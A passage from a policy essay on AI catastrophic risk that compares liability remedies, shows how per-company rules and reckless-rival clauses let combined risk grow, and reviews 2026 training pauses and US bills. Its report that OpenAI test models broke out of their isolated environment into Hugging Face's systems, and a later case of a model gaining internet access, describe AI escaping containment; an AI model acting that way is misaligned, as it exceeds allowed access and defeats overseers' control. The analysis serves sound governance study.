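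| Apocalypse insurance | Perhaps prediction markets | Unsettled, but probably states | Developers would owe money to people in every country | Stops only those who can't pay in advance |
| Tan's collateral | An independent certifier | Whoever holds the collateral | Rival states would have to trust the same certifier | It may accept the loss as the price of dominance |
| Shared prize or windfall clause | Whoever sets the share, though a full pledge needs no estimate | Courts or a treaty body, against a winner that may be too powerful | Bova and colleagues leave this open | Works only if it values what the others receive |

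Most of these remedies require the same risk estimates as a budget, and several also require a price for human survival. They have an advantage over a budget when the actor seeks profit and the possible harm is small enough for it to pay for. Damages for near misses could make a company more careful about accidents it would survive, and some of that care would also reduce the risk of ruin.

States are harder to influence. Weil notes that liability starts to break down if a government takes over AI development, and a treaty in which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments may not be feasible. A government that taxed its own project would be paying itself. A required payment can still restrain a private actor with motives other than profit, such as a founder who expects to save the world, if the actor has to raise the money before going ahead. The founder's investors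 and insurers then help decide whether the project is worth the risk.

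## Do the rules for AI developers limit their combined risk?

The main rules for AI developers apply to each company separately, and often to each model separately. This is true of the laws of California and New York, the EU's code of practice and the companies' own safety policies, and none of them covers the combined risk from different developers. Every company can therefore obey the rules while the combined risk grows with the number of companies.

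### What the heads of AI companies say about the risk

In September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, though that phrase may also cover outcomes short of ruin. Earlier that year, Elon Musk of xAI put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk non-zero without giving a number. These estimates are for AI worldwide, not just the speaker's own company. If five developers contributed equally and independently to a 25% risk, each one's share would be about 5.6%.

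In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers can change the chance of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", which could mean 1% or one in a billion. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that safe development is possible. He also believes a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

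Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their reasons include scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks. They also value competition between developers because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition does have these benefits, but each new competitor may also bring a new risk.

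### What the laws measure

While legislators were still debating the California and New York bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that both had moved away from liability and towards transparency. The bills would require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models. Both are now law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks of this kind as an emerging consensus among regulators.

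California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. In both states the harm must come from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. So the definition fits a single model that helps someone make a weapon much better than it fits damage that builds up across several companies' systems. Neither state sets a maximum probability, so a developer whose published policy tolerated a 1/1000 risk of ruin could comply by describing the policy accurately and following it.

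The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, goes further by asking them to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed. But each developer writes its own criteria, which apply to the risks from its own model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in 2026 to show how it meets the California and EU rules, lists "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence for its risk assessments. OpenAI can thus use what it learns from other models to judge how dangerous its own may be, but this doesn't require it to add their risks together.

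### What the companies promise if a rival is more reckless

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from an absolute standard. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, which top management can accept or reject.

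Under a separate clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

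Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in its 2024 and 2025 versions. If another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate. Version 3, from February 2026, distinguishes the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

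The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they have much less value to society unless every relevant developer adopts them. Whether Google adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others do.

All three companies therefore set themselves standards that don't mention anyone else's risk but let them relax or withhold some safeguards when rivals are less careful. When they do this, they are judging only their marginal risk.

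### Should a developer answer only for the risk it adds?

The case for judging AI developers by their marginal risk is strongest when their models' dangers overlap. If one company has already released a model that will help anybody make a biological weapon, a second company that withholds the same help protects almost no one. The second company may do harm by stopping development if its customers, staff and computing power go to a less careful rival.

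But every company can reason this way. Suppose that five developers could each release a model with this ability, and that there is a 2% chance that someone will use it to destroy the world, whether one model is available or all five. As long as one of the others releases its model, each developer adds no risk by releasing its own. Under a rule that limited only added risk, all five could go ahead. The world would then run a 2% risk that it could have avoided if none of them had released a model, but the risk counted against the five developers would add up to zero.

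The argument that one developer adds little to the total risk is much weaker when the dangers are separate, as with five systems that might each escape human control. If each developer runs an independent 2% risk, the combined risk is 9.6%. If one stops, the combined risk falls to 7.8%, so stopping removes 1.8 of the 2 percentage points that its system would add if the others didn't exist. As with American spacecraft and Mars, other actors' recklessness doesn't make the developer's own contribution small.

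Amodei argues instead that Anthropic's example makes its rivals safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If a careful developer runs a 1% risk and four rivals run 2% each, their combined risk is 8.7%. Without the careful developer, the combined risk would be the same if each rival ran a risk of about 2.25%. The careful developer's presence is therefore worthwhile if its example lowers each rival's risk by more than about 0.25 percentage points, which is a small improvement.

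However, Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the field. If the careful developer's presence instead raised each rival's risk from 2% to 2.25%, it would add 1.8 percentage points to the combined risk, twice as much as its own system adds. His main evidence for a good influence comes from recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and those companies then become more interested in it. This is a plausible way for practices to spread, but it is weak evidence of how much risk they remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's lead also pushes others to race to superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks the example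 is less powerful.

The clauses about reckless rivals can also raise the combined risk. Suppose five developers have each promised to keep their risk to 0.1%, and one of them releases a system with a 2% risk. Each of the others may then relax its own limit if doing so adds less than one percentage point to the combined risk and it stays safer than the reckless rival. Under this rule, all four relax their limits to 1%.

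| Situation | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| All five keep to 0.1% | 0.5% |
| One goes to 2%, four keep to 0.1% | 2.4% |
| One goes to 2%, one relaxes to 1%, three keep to 0.1% | 3.3% |
| One goes to 2%, four relax to 1% | 5.9% |

Each of the four changes passes the test by itself, but together they add 3.5 percentage points, more than the reckless developer did. If that developer then returned to 0.1% and the others stayed at 1%, the combined risk would still be 4.0%. A better test would judge each change by the combined risk if every developer in the same position made it, and the four changes would fail that test.

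### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies can also do more than the rules require. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two developments that had alarmed the company. During internal tests, its models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

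Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join in. Days earlier, it had said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The next month, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought the companies might find it hard to agree.

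OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safeguards the company has adopted since then. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

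On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

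The AI Futures Project thought less highly of the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results of the group's model, which covers two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Modelled median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
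| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | The milestones arrive about 2 and 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | The milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The first figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure also measures only lost time. If six weeks of work on security and alignment makes the next model safer, the delay will have helped even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Anthropic is trying the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the figures in the table assume that the company continues the practice until AI has automated this work. Amodei proposes requiring the longer wait by law.

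One developer's extra care has only a limited effect on the combined risk. If five developers each carry an independent 2% risk, the combined risk is 9.6%. It falls to 8.7% if one of them halves its risk, and to 4.9% if all five do.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries probably need an agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly if China was determined to race. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China but considers a pause infeasible. His plan might succeed without China's cooperation if a year or two of careful work is enough, but not if safety takes a decade, because the US couldn't delay that long and keep its lead.

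American restraint might achieve more than this comparison implies. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal them, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. A leader that considers only its own system's risk will therefore underestimate what it could achieve by slowing down.

OpenAI now supports limits on everyone. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which it published in October 2026, called for "collective action among frontier labs" along with government measures to pace development. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and ask developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.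 Like COSPAR's count of spores, perplexity is a rough guide to danger that outsiders might be able to check. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but an evolving limit will restrain companies only if they can't loosen it themselves.

### The bills of late 2026

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have defined catastrophic risk without the states' requirement that the harm come from a single incident, so a regulator could more easily have counted harm that many incidents cause together.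 The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Officials might struggle to show that a 1/1000 risk of killing everyone was imminent, even though it amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

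*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | The regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used for development |
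| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government must approve a model before release | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None |

None of these provisions caps the total risk from all developers. To limit that total, a standard for each model would have to become stricter as the number of models grew, just like the limit for each falling satellite. A single agency that examined every company's models could work out how strict the standard should be far more easily than any one company could.

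The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting the companies' combined risk, since the regulator could consider the other companies when setting each one's pace. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027.

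California may act sooner. On 8 December, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that a very large developer may devote to frontier AI research, starting in April 2027. It would also make developers wait before using a new model to automate that research. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues welcome the bill and think, quite optimistically, that it might give the world about an extra year. They warn that companies could get around the bill by doing research with smaller models, which it exempts, and that independent checks on computing power would begin only in October 2028.

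The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage, but no percentage would limit the total amount of research. A company that doubled its computing power could double its research under the same cap, and each new developer would get its own allowance. A limit on the combined research of all developers would keep the total from growing in either way, but someone would have to divide that limit among rivals, as COSPAR once divided the risk of contaminating Mars.
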